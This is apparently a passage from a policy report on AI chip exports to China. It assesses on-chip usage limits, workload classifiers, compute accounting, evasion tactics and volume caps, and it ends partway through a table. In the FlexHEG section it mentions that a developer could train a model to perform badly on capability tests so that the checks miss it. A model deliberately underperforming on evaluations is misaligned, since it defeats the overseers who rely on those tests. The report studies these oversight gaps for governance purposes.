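The limit depends on slow links preventing groups of chips from training a model together, which has become less certain. In ordinary training, each group processes its share of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of results is 2 terabytes, which takes 33 minutes to send at 1 GB/s. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

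Newer methods let each group train separately for many steps and then combine only the net changes. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose machines synchronised once every 38 minutes. A developer can also compress the changes. At half a byte per parameter, the changes to the trillion-parameter model would come to 500 gigabytes, which would take about eight minutes to send, or perhaps 17 if hundreds of groups had to combine their results. Groups that trained for 38 minutes and then paused for 17 would lose about 30% of their time. In 90 days, 390 groups could still do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and more if they kept training while the data moved.

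That calculation assumes the method works as well with hundreds of groups and a very large model as it does on a small scale. It may not, because the copies of the model that the groups train separately drift apart, and the combined model may then learn less from each FLOP. The largest examples Ansari cites, in April 2026, are models of up to 10 billion parameters that startups had trained across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training a model of that size on as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which one group of 256 H200s could do in a little over 100 days. These examples show that training over slow links is possible, but not that it can produce a frontier model.

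But a Chinese cloud company would have an easier task than the startups. Its groups could all be in one building, with identical machines and reliable connections, and 1 GB/s is faster than most internet links. In a passage that Ansari quotes, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called the long-term value of networking limits "increasingly questionable" because researchers had found ways to train with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

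The seller could respond by making the connection even slower. At 10 megabytes a second, each group could still send and receive all the text in the example above, but 500 gigabytes of changes would take 14 hours to send. But loading a new model the size of K3 would take 39 hours, and services that handle images or video might not work at all. Ansari found no quantitative study of which speed would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate large-scale computing, and the 1 GB/s figure is only an example from a request for comments.

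### Telling training from inference

Workload classification is a way to estimate what a chip is doing from records of its power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic, without reading the customer's code or data. Training usually draws high power steadily for days or weeks, and the chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Inference activity rises and falls with the number of users, and the chips spend more of their time fetching weights from memory. A program called a classifier learns to recognise these patterns.

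Classifiers trained on records from an MIT computing system have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if banned training runs were rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are banned training runs, and the classifier is right about 95% of the banned runs and 95% of the other jobs. It flags 95 banned runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. An inspector could look into 590 alarms, but a chip that automatically blocked every flagged job would repeatedly shut down its owner's ordinary services.

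The 95% figure also comes from users who had no reason to disguise their work. A developer trying to hide training could add pointless calculations, vary the power use or mix training with inference on the same machines. Ansari found no systematic tests against this kind of evasion. Training over slow links would be even harder to detect, because chips that synchronise only occasionally don't produce the usual pattern of network traffic.

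The seller could allow only approved work instead of guessing what a chip is being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware that would, for example, block training across more than 16 chips. It also describes workload approval, in which the chip runs only jobs that a verifier has signed in advance. It rates approval as moderately feasible within two to five years, but says the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. If so, Chinese companies would have to show their methods to an examiner acceptable to the United States before they could use chips they had bought, and few would be likely to agree to that.

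Even a perfect classifier would miss much of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts at problems. The model makes these attempts through inference, and only the later weight updates look like ordinary training.

The earlier formulas and utilisation rates give a rough idea of the proportions. Per active parameter, generating a token takes 2 FLOP at 10% of the chip's rated speed and learning from it takes 6 at 40%, so the time each part takes is in the ratio

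2/0.10 : 6/0.40 = 20 : 15.

Generation then takes 57% of the chips' time if the developer trains on every attempt. If it trains on only one token in ten, because most attempts are of little use for training, generation takes 93%. The real share depends on the model and the task, but a ban on training could easily miss more than half of the work.

The developer could do the rest on chips without the limit. H200s restricted to inference could generate the attempts and send the text to Huawei accelerators, which would adjust the weights. Even at 1 GB/s, sending an updated copy of a model the size of K3 back to the H200s would take 23 minutes. The H200s could also write training material for a different model, and no classifier could tell from the chips' activity what the owner meant to do with the text.

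Cluster-size limits have a smaller gap of the same kind. With 40 billion active parameters, a group of 256 H200s used only to adjust weights could train on about 420,000 tokens a second. If the developer kept one in ten generated tokens, about 13 other groups could generate enough to keep that group supplied. The developer could therefore use some 3,700 chips for a single reinforcement-learning run instead of 256. This seriously weakens the limit, though 3,700 is still far fewer than 100,000 chips working together.

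A reliable ban on training would still matter to China, because it would prevent China from using the H200s for the initial training of models on trillions of tokens of text. A chip restricted to inference would compete with Huawei where Huawei is strongest, so it would probably add less to China's AI capabilities, and Beijing would have less reason to allow its import.

### A programmable rule-checker

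Each limit so far builds one kind of rule into the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the rules change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that the rule-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware, and that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device.

Petrie and colleagues develop the design, which would work as follows:

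1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
2. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it.
3. The guarantee processor compares the work with a set of rules in its firmware and blocks any operation that would break one.
4. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the owner installs an update that may contain new rules. If the owner doesn't, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator or restricts it to basic work.

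The rules could include the limits already described, such as a maximum cluster size or a licence for large jobs. They could also apply to a model instead of a chip. Each guarantee processor would send its results to the next with a signed record of all the computing that had gone into them. The processors could then block any training run that passed, say, 10^25 FLOP, however many chips it used.

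In principle, this answers both objections to the simpler limits. Spreading a training run over slow links wouldn't evade the limit, because the records would travel with the weights. The attempts generated for reinforcement learning would also count towards the total. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge an open problem, which is that the results of uncounted computing could be disguised as ordinary training data. If a cluster of Huawei chips generated a billion attempts, a guarantee processor would receive only a file of text. They think the problem is probably solvable.

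Huawei's chips are a problem for the whole approach when the buyer is China. Petrie and colleagues accept that some computing will always remain outside the system. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that an international body keep a register of AI chips that lack the mechanism. Both works mainly concern agreements in which rival states accept limits on themselves. A sale of H200s would involve no such agreement, and Huawei could keep making chips without a guarantee processor.

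FlexHEG could also limit a model's capability directly, which none of the other limits does. The device could require the developer to test the model at intervals during training, and could stop the run if the model scored too high. This comes closer than any other proposal to enforcing test 3 as a seller would want. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

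The design helps somewhat with test 2, which concerns barred uses. Under a rule Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, a model trained on FlexHEG chips could run only on other approved FlexHEG chips, so a state could show that a civilian model was running only in known civilian data centres. But the guarantee processor can't determine what people will do with the results. In their example, a model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities does the same calculation whether the owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

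China would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design it together or each supply their own guarantee processor, with the device locking itself if the two disagreed. They hope this duplication would raise the cost of the security features only from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Buying an American company's chip with an American rule-checker inside would require much more trust. The Chinese government already suspects that ordinary Nvidia chips might contain back doors, and a FlexHEG chip would openly contain a processor that could disable it.

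### How much of this exists

Ansari sorts the mechanisms into four levels of maturity. Currently deployable mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes. Near-term ones need engineering but no basic research. Mechanisms that require research and development (R&D) are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to being built. Ansari took the ratings from published work, choosing the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware.

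| Limit | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered licences | Counters and signed firmware on the H100 | A meter that can withstand its owner | Requires R&D |
| Cluster-size limits | Fast links within groups of chips | A lock that confines them to an approved group | Speculative on the chip, near-term in outside equipment |
| Workload classification | Classifiers for cooperative cloud users | Tests against users who disguise their work | Deployable with cooperative users, near-term with others |
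| FlexHEG | Open-source security processors and some single-chip attestation | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and rules that work across many chips | Requires R&D |

The near-term rating for cluster-size limits would give a seller little reassurance, because the buyer would own the equipment outside the chip in a Chinese data centre. A classifier that relies on the data centre's own power and network records would have the same problem.

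CNAS sounded more optimistic in 2024, when it said that companies had already widely deployed much of the necessary technology. Phones use similar functions to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The two assessments are compatible because the parts exist but nobody has built the finished system. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, for example, attestation on accelerators didn't yet cover jobs that used several chips, so it was too limited for large training runs. One part of FlexHEG has reached the prototype stage. Researchers have used existing security features to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

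CNAS estimated that leading companies could close the remaining gaps with 18 months to four years of dedicated work. On the shorter estimate, they would have had a secure system in mid-2025 if they had begun at once. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms with no working prototype, and cited an estimate that chips with such features would take another four years to become widespread. A seller wouldn't have to wait for them to become widespread, since only the chips it sold to the rival would need the limit, but it would have to wait for a new chip. Engineers can't add security blocks or a sealed enclosure to the circuits of an existing H200, so a limit on today's stock would have to come through firmware, the least secure option.

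CNAS recommended starting with firmware licences for exports to countries with a high risk of diversion, and hardening the technology before relying on it against determined opponents. It said the technology would need substantial testing before being used in more hostile conditions, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

Researchers who favour strict controls generally don't expect on-chip limits to be enough on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on the speed of links between chips, four include kill switches and three include licences enforced by firmware. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, supported by cameras and separate measurements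 of power and network traffic. China has not agreed to any such inspection or monitoring of the H200s it has bought.

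## Can the computing done on sold chips be counted?

The United States could let the buyer use the chips freely but require an account of the work done on them, instead of selling chips that block certain work. Compute accounting means recording how much computing a set of chips has done and matching the record to the work their owner declares. If a data centre did 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter and an auditor can trace nearly all of it to declared jobs, probably nobody trained a large model there in secret.

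*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could earn more.

### The parts of an account

An account has four parts:

1. A register lists every chip by serial number, with its owner and location.
2. A counter in each chip adds up the operations it performs. At set intervals the chip signs the total, so that nobody can alter it afterwards.
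3. The owner declares its training runs and services, in enough detail for an auditor to work out how much computing each should have taken.
4. The auditor adds up the counters, subtracts the declared jobs and investigates whatever is left. The auditor also tests whether the declarations are true.

BIS could set up a register without new technology, but it would have to change its rules. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, not which ones are in a building now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves buyers in advance. It could extend that requirement to other data centres.

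Signed counters are further from being ready. Ansari points out that software can access the H100's existing counters through its firmware, so an owner who tampered with the firmware might be able to change the reading before the chip signed it. The counter would also have to record the type of arithmetic, because an H200 does 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit.

Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

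### Shavit's proposal for checking training runs

The idea of checking such declarations against the chips goes back to Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. It depends on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains. The check would work as follows:

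1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the work, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. The auditor takes a hash from a chip and asks for the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
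4. The auditor repeats a few short stretches of the training, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and checks that the results nearly match.

The data and settings almost completely determine the weights, and the method relies on this. A developer would probably find it very hard to invent a different history that led to the same weights. A transcript that the auditor has accepted also shows how much computing the run took and what data went into it.

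Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a provably secure way to detect false transcripts. But if every run had to start from random weights that the auditor could check, a developer couldn't report one long run as several short ones. A developer could also commit to its training data in advance, though this doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training.

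Shavit suggested that the American and Chinese governments might be able to prevent or reverse some restrictions if they could agree on permitted uses for export-controlled chips and verify that Chinese companies kept to them. But the proposal covered only training, and it had no straightforward way to distinguish AI from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

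Baker and colleagues extend the idea to inference and divide the auditor's task into four claims to verify: the owner really did the declared work, the work followed the rules, the known data centres did nothing else, and there are no hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence, and each layer could in principle support all four claims.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
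| Functions in the chip | Signed records of the code, data and results | Flaws in the chip's security |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best taps need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Imprecise estimates of the work done |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
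| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted messages | Uncertain results that others can't easily check |

It makes sense to use several layers because a cheat could defeat any one of them. The three layers that rely on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that an owner could get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

### A ledger for 100,000 H200s

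Suppose a Chinese company runs 100,000 H200s for 90 days. At their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they could do

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The signed counters add up to 3.0 × 10^26, and the company declares jobs that explain 2.4 × 10^26. The entries below are illustrative.

| Entry | FLOP | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 7.7 × 10^26 | 100% |
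| Total on the counters | 3.0 × 10^26 | 39% |
| Declared: one large training run | 4.8 × 10^25 | 6% |
| Declared: smaller runs and experiments | 1.9 × 10^26 | 25% |
| Declared: a chat service | 2 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 6 × 10^25 | 8% |

The auditor can work out the size of the large run from its declaration. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chat service generated 25 trillion tokens with the 40-billion-parameter model used earlier, at 8 × 10^10 FLOP per token.

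The unexplained computing is large by Chinese standards. It is two and a half times Kimi K3's estimated training run and more than twice that of Doubao-pro, the largest known Chinese run. It is also six times the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". It is modest by American standards, at 12% of Grok 4's training run and perhaps 1.5% of the largest run in late 2026, if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4. At 40% utilisation, the company could have done it in about 18 days on all its chips, or over the whole quarter on 19,500 of them.

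The gap is probably too large to be undeclared inference. If the declared training ran at 40% of the rated speed and the chat service at 10%, together they took up about four-fifths of the chips' time. Undeclared inference at 10% in the remaining fifth would have added only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The gap could still have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues distinguish between the operations a training run requires and those the hardware performs. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the usual six operations per parameter to eight, so a declared 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a reading of about 3.2 × 10^26. The company could explain the entire gap by saying that it repeated about three-quarters of the first pass.

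The auditor could test this explanation by running a sample of the declared code and measuring how many operations the hardware performs. Baker and colleagues also suggest limiting how many extra operations a company may claim. The strictest limit would be zero, but the company would then have to stop repeating calculations, which would make training much less efficient.

If the auditor can't detect a 1% difference, the company could hide 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as Kimi K2's entire training run used. With an error of 8%, it could hide a run the size of K3's.

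### Testing whether the declarations are true

To leave no gap, a dishonest company could claim to have run the same job twice, or declare code full of useless calculations that its chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for unused calculations and requiring the company to reproduce intermediate results. They consider padded code the hardest of these tricks to counter. A company could also join records of different runs, and an auditor who repeated only a few stretches would probably miss the joins. Checking every stretch with tests that need little computing would be more likely to find them.

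Another approach is to measure the chips from outside, so that the auditor doesn't have to trust their counters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor clamped to the power supply of one H200 to record 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned how the current behaved during idling and inference, then raised an alarm when it behaved differently. The program was given no examples of training, so the method didn't depend on the auditor guessing how a cheat might disguise training.

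The program detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. Kimpson reports that two earlier studies used programs that learned from examples of training. Those programs were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary use, but their detection rate fell below 50% when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways. One of the studies recovered most of the loss with a second test.

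The main weakness of Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work. The program sets its alarm threshold from 340 five-second samples of this work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training (90 seconds) to the recording, the program completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. The program still raised no alarm on permitted work and detected ordinary training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the fault. A Chinese company could try to corrupt the recording in this way if the auditor made it on the company's own chips.

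False alarms could also be a problem. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, though the true rate is very uncertain because there was only one event. The auditor would have to look for patterns across many chips.

Kimpson's test also used a small, 168-million-parameter model and permitted only idling and inference. Nearly all the declared work in the ledger above is training, so the auditor would have to distinguish declared training from secret training, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

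### Why a count is not a limit

Even if the company explained the whole gap, its declared training run would be twice the size of K3's. Its truthful account would show that the American chips had helped train a model larger than any known Chinese one, but without an agreed ceiling the company would have broken no rule.

A ceiling on the total doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the seller allows 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a third of what the counters recorded. Spent on the 40-billion-parameter model, this yields

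10^26 / (8 × 10^10) = 1.25 × 10^15 tokens,

enough to keep about 3.2 million AI agents writing at 50 tokens a second for the whole period. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would need 117 days to generate that much text, so the ceiling wouldn't restrict inference at all. As with a metered licence, the company could instead spend the allowance on training, in a run four times the size of K3's.

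The seller could set separate ceilings for each training run, for all training and for inference, and check the declarations against them. It would need to revise the ceilings regularly as chips and training methods improved.

The two sides would also have to agree on what happens when the company passes a ceiling or can't explain a gap. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. The auditor could ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely or demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The governments behind the agreement could also impose partial penalties, so that a cheat couldn't profit from repeated small, ambiguous breaches.

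Unless the chips had metered licences, the seller could only refuse new deliveries or ask the Chinese government to act. A quarterly account might also arrive too late to stop the unexplained run, which could have finished in 18 days. Daily readings would let the seller ask questions while the run was still going.

### Chips outside the register

A perfect account of the computing done on H200s would omit what their owner did on other chips, such as Huawei's. This matters even if the seller only wants to control the use of its own products. The owner could run a permitted video-recommendation service on the H200s and move its frontier training to the Huawei chips that used to run the service. Its declarations about the H200s would be true and complete, but the sale would still have freed computing power for the rival's best models. The gain would be smaller than if the owner trained on the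 H200s, because Huawei's chips are weaker at training.

The company could also split one training run between H200s and Huawei chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers are getting better at combining different kinds of hardware, so they could add older, unregistered chips to a run and pass a threshold without the regulator's knowledge. Shavit's rule about random starting weights would catch a company that began a run on Huawei chips and finished it on H200s, but not one that used the H200s first, declared that part accurately and then continued on other chips.

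The main proposal is to register chips at the factory. Shavit proposes that an international group of governments track each chip from there to its final owner, which is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie would also register the factories and the important data centres. They think the system could govern the most powerful models even if it missed small amounts of computing. China would have to open its own factories to this monitoring, a much larger concession than accepting conditions on imported chips.

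Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The buildings it had identified house only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require fewer chips, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail.

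Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could repeat K3's training in about 70 days. Governments would therefore also need informants, sales records and intelligence.

Hidden inference is even harder to rule out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that monitoring what models are used for gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant chips, because inference needs so few. The 16 H200s that could run K3 for an army would do about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, or 0.004% of the total recorded by the counters. A count of the chips' computing can't realistically be precise enough to detect military use that small.

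### Keeping models and data secret

A Chinese developer would not want to show an American auditor its weights, training data or customers' messages. Shavit proposes that the developer at first hand over only hashes of these files. It would later bring the files themselves to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The computers would confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat parts of the training and report whether the checks passed.

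In Baker and colleagues' version, the auditor provides and secures the computers, and the developer controls what information leaves the building. A pass-or-fail result reveals almost nothing and is far too short to contain a model's weights, which can take up terabytes. But a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal a valuable algorithm, so the developer would have good reason to insist on very short answers.

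The auditor also needs the repeated work to give the same result. Different chips can round numbers differently, and even the same chip may add numbers in a different order each time. For inference, Baker and colleagues think the two sides could remove these differences by recording the random choices, grouping requests the same way and using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they would probably have to accept an approximate match, which would make cheating easier.

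*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers check an AI provider's work by repeating only part of it. AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the data passing between them. The customer picks some blocks and training steps, and a protected area of a processor repeats only those. A chip seller could use the same principle.

The company would also have to keep customers' messages until the auditor had decided which to check. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data. To protect privacy, they suggest deleting the messages after a few days, keeping them in the customer's own country or letting large customers hold their own records. They would exempt small customers, so the auditor would have to make sure a large customer wasn't posing as many small ones.

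*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. A gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves. The auditor would receive only the hashes, and the company could watch the cable that carries them to make sure nothing else gets out. The auditor would later pick some of the hashes, and the company would have to supply the matching data to a protected facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

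The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the training itself. It also doesn't require either side to trust a processor made by the other, which might appeal to a Chinese government worried about back doors in American chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. However, the design depends on someone guarding the site to make sure there are no other cables, and guarding a site in China would need the government's consent.

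## Does a cap on the number of chips limit the gain?

A volume cap limits what China can gain from a sale without requiring anyone to monitor how the chips are used. Usage limits have to hold in the buyer's data centre, and compute accounting needs the buyer's records, but the seller can decide how many chips to ship before shipping any. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the choice that really mattered was one of quantity, between selling chips like the H200 by the hundred thousand and selling them by the million.

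### Why a cap sets an upper limit

Displaced domestic chips and replaced foreign computing normally only reduce the uplift from a sale, so

uplift ≤ number of chips sold,

counted in H200 equivalents. If the United States sells 100,000 H200s, China gains at most the computing power of 100,000 H200s, whether the buyers train models, run agents or work for the army. The seller can skip the difficult estimates of Huawei's unsold stock and of rented computing. The exception would be a Chinese rule that tied H200 purchases to purchases of spare Huawei chips.

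The cap doesn't cover smuggled chips, so it limits China's gain only if there are few of them. The licence limits the number of legal chips, and on-chip verification helps reduce smuggling. Location checks suit this purpose because detecting a smuggled chip doesn't require knowing what it is computing.

Better methods can still improve China's AI under a cap. A cap can also be too high to matter much. No single buyer could have assembled all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved, but together they could do about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is two-thirds of the compute that the largest American training run may have used by November 2026.

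### The January 2026 rule

The United States already has a volume cap. It is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers direct exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips that were on sale in the United States when it appeared. A chip must fall below two limits:

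- a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where the H200 scores about 15,800;
- a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, where the H200 has 4,800.

The cap applies to each product separately. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. Because both totals are for the same product, the cap equals half the number of chips shipped to those American customers. If they have received 1.8 million H200s since 2024, China and Macau may receive 900,000 altogether.

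The exporter must also meet several other conditions:

- **Supply.** The exports must not delay any order from an American customer, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm the specifications of every shipment before it leaves the United States. It may test a sample.
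- **Customer checks.** The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes. The buyer has to explain how it screens its own customers and protects the site.
- **Remote access.** The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

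None of these conditions requires on-chip verification. The laboratory measures what a chip can do, which does not predict how its owner will use it.

The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 planned yearly caps on chip sales to some countries (GZERO Media, 2025). Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could not buy powerful chips at all. Every other country, such as Mexico or Switzerland, had a yearly limit on what it could buy without special permission. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule. Because its caps did not apply to China, the rule offers no precedent for how many chips to sell a rival.

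### Can BIS enforce the rule?

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former US official Chris McGuire calls the rule "strategically incoherent" because it treats the chips as a serious danger but creates a way to sell them. He thinks the conditions would probably block most or all exports if BIS applied them faithfully, and would not address the dangers that led to export controls if BIS applied them loosely.

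Memory makers have sold out their production, so Nvidia probably can't make more H200s for China without reducing supply to American buyers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which use the same memory stacks. Because a B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

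However, IFP found only weak public evidence that selling chips already in stock would deprive American customers. Nvidia had about 950,000 H200s in March, by IFP's count, and few buyers outside China. McGuire's claim that a faithful reading would block most exports therefore seems too strong for chips already made. Whether a sale counts as a diversion depends partly on price. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered about $27,000 a chip, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. The sale would be a diversion if even one American customer wanted the chips at the lower price.

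The customer checks are weaker still. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so it is unrealistic to expect companies to refuse to serve them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips arrive, because an H200 has no kill switch and a company that has bought hundreds of thousands at once may not care if BIS refuses its next order.

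These criticisms weaken the cap itself much less. BIS can keep the total within the limit without China's help, because it can add up its licences and every chip has to pass through the United States for testing. It would mainly have to check the exporter's figure for American sales. CNAS estimated in January that the cap would allow 890,000 H200 equivalents, and the approvals stopped just short of that. This is some evidence that BIS took the limit seriously, but the match may be a coincidence, since CNAS was working from estimates.

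McGuire would prefer to sell no AI chips to China, which amounts to a cap of zero. A practical advantage is that any H200 found there must have been smuggled. Once hundreds of thousands are there legally, an investigator has to work out which ones are licensed. Signed replies from the chips would help with this.

The administration defends the sales mainly on economic grounds. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's announcement that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, President Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The benefit to taxpayers is small. IAPS estimates that the 25% fee could raise at most about $6.75 billion, or 0.13% of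 a year's federal taxes.

The rule also aims to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States in a way that harms American security. By that standard, China could close much of the gap before the policy failed. Critics such as McGuire want the United States to keep a large lead, so they would object to sales that could count as a success under the rule.

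### Caps that grow

A cap set as a share of American sales rises with those sales. CNAS estimates that American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. Suppose American customers buy 1 million of a new chip in its first year, 3 million in its second and 9 million in its third, and that a 50% cap applies throughout.

| Year | Bought in the US that year | US total so far | Cap on total sales to China |
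|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 2 | 3 million | 4 million | 2 million |
| 3 | 9 million | 13 million | 6.5 million |

The cap grows thirteenfold in two years without any change to the rule. It guarantees that American buyers have at least twice as many of these chips as Chinese buyers, but sets no fixed limit on what China can do with them.

The H200 is past this stage. IAPS expected the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, but IFP's later figures show that Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s outside China in the last quarter of 2025, down from 791,000 at the peak in 2024. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would have risen by just 11,500. The 50% rule therefore works almost like a fixed cap for an old chip that Americans have stopped buying.

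McGuire worries more about what happens if BIS applies the same formula to newer chips. He calculates that half of American purchases of the Blackwell GB300 could come to 2.5 million chips. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, so together they would equal more than 6 million H200s, or seven times the sales approved in 2026.

A yearly cap has a different problem, because the chips from earlier years keep working. If each chip lasts L years, then after n years

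stock = yearly sales × the smaller of n and L.

If China buys 200,000 chips a year and each lasts five years, it has 200,000 after the first year, 600,000 after the third and 1 million after the fifth. From then on, new chips only replace the ones that wear out. A yearly limit of 200,000 therefore allows more chips by the fifth year than a single sale of 880,000. The chips may also last longer than five years. IFP reports that Google still fully uses its eight-year-old AI chips, and with an eight-year life China's stock would reach 1.6 million.

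The total grows faster if the limit counts chips and the permitted chip keeps improving. If each year's model is 50% faster than the last, five years of sales add up to

200,000 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴) ≈ 2.6 million

chips of the first year's kind. The January rule avoids both problems for the H200, since it counts all American shipments of one model and limits China's total to half of them.

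### The ratio of American to Chinese computing

Many people in this debate measure the American lead as a ratio. If the United States has computing power U and China has C, a sale of x changes the ratio from U/C to

U/(C + x) = (U/C) × C/(C + x).

The ratio therefore falls to C/(C + x) of its previous value, however much computing the United States has. A given sale looks more alarming when the estimate of C is smaller.

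Most of the figures in this calculation come from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 26.1 million H100s in 2026 and Chinese companies about 630,000. It expected three-quarters of the American output to stay in the United States if none went to China. The table shows the result for those estimates and three others, adding 880,000 H200s each time.

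| What it counts | US | China | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
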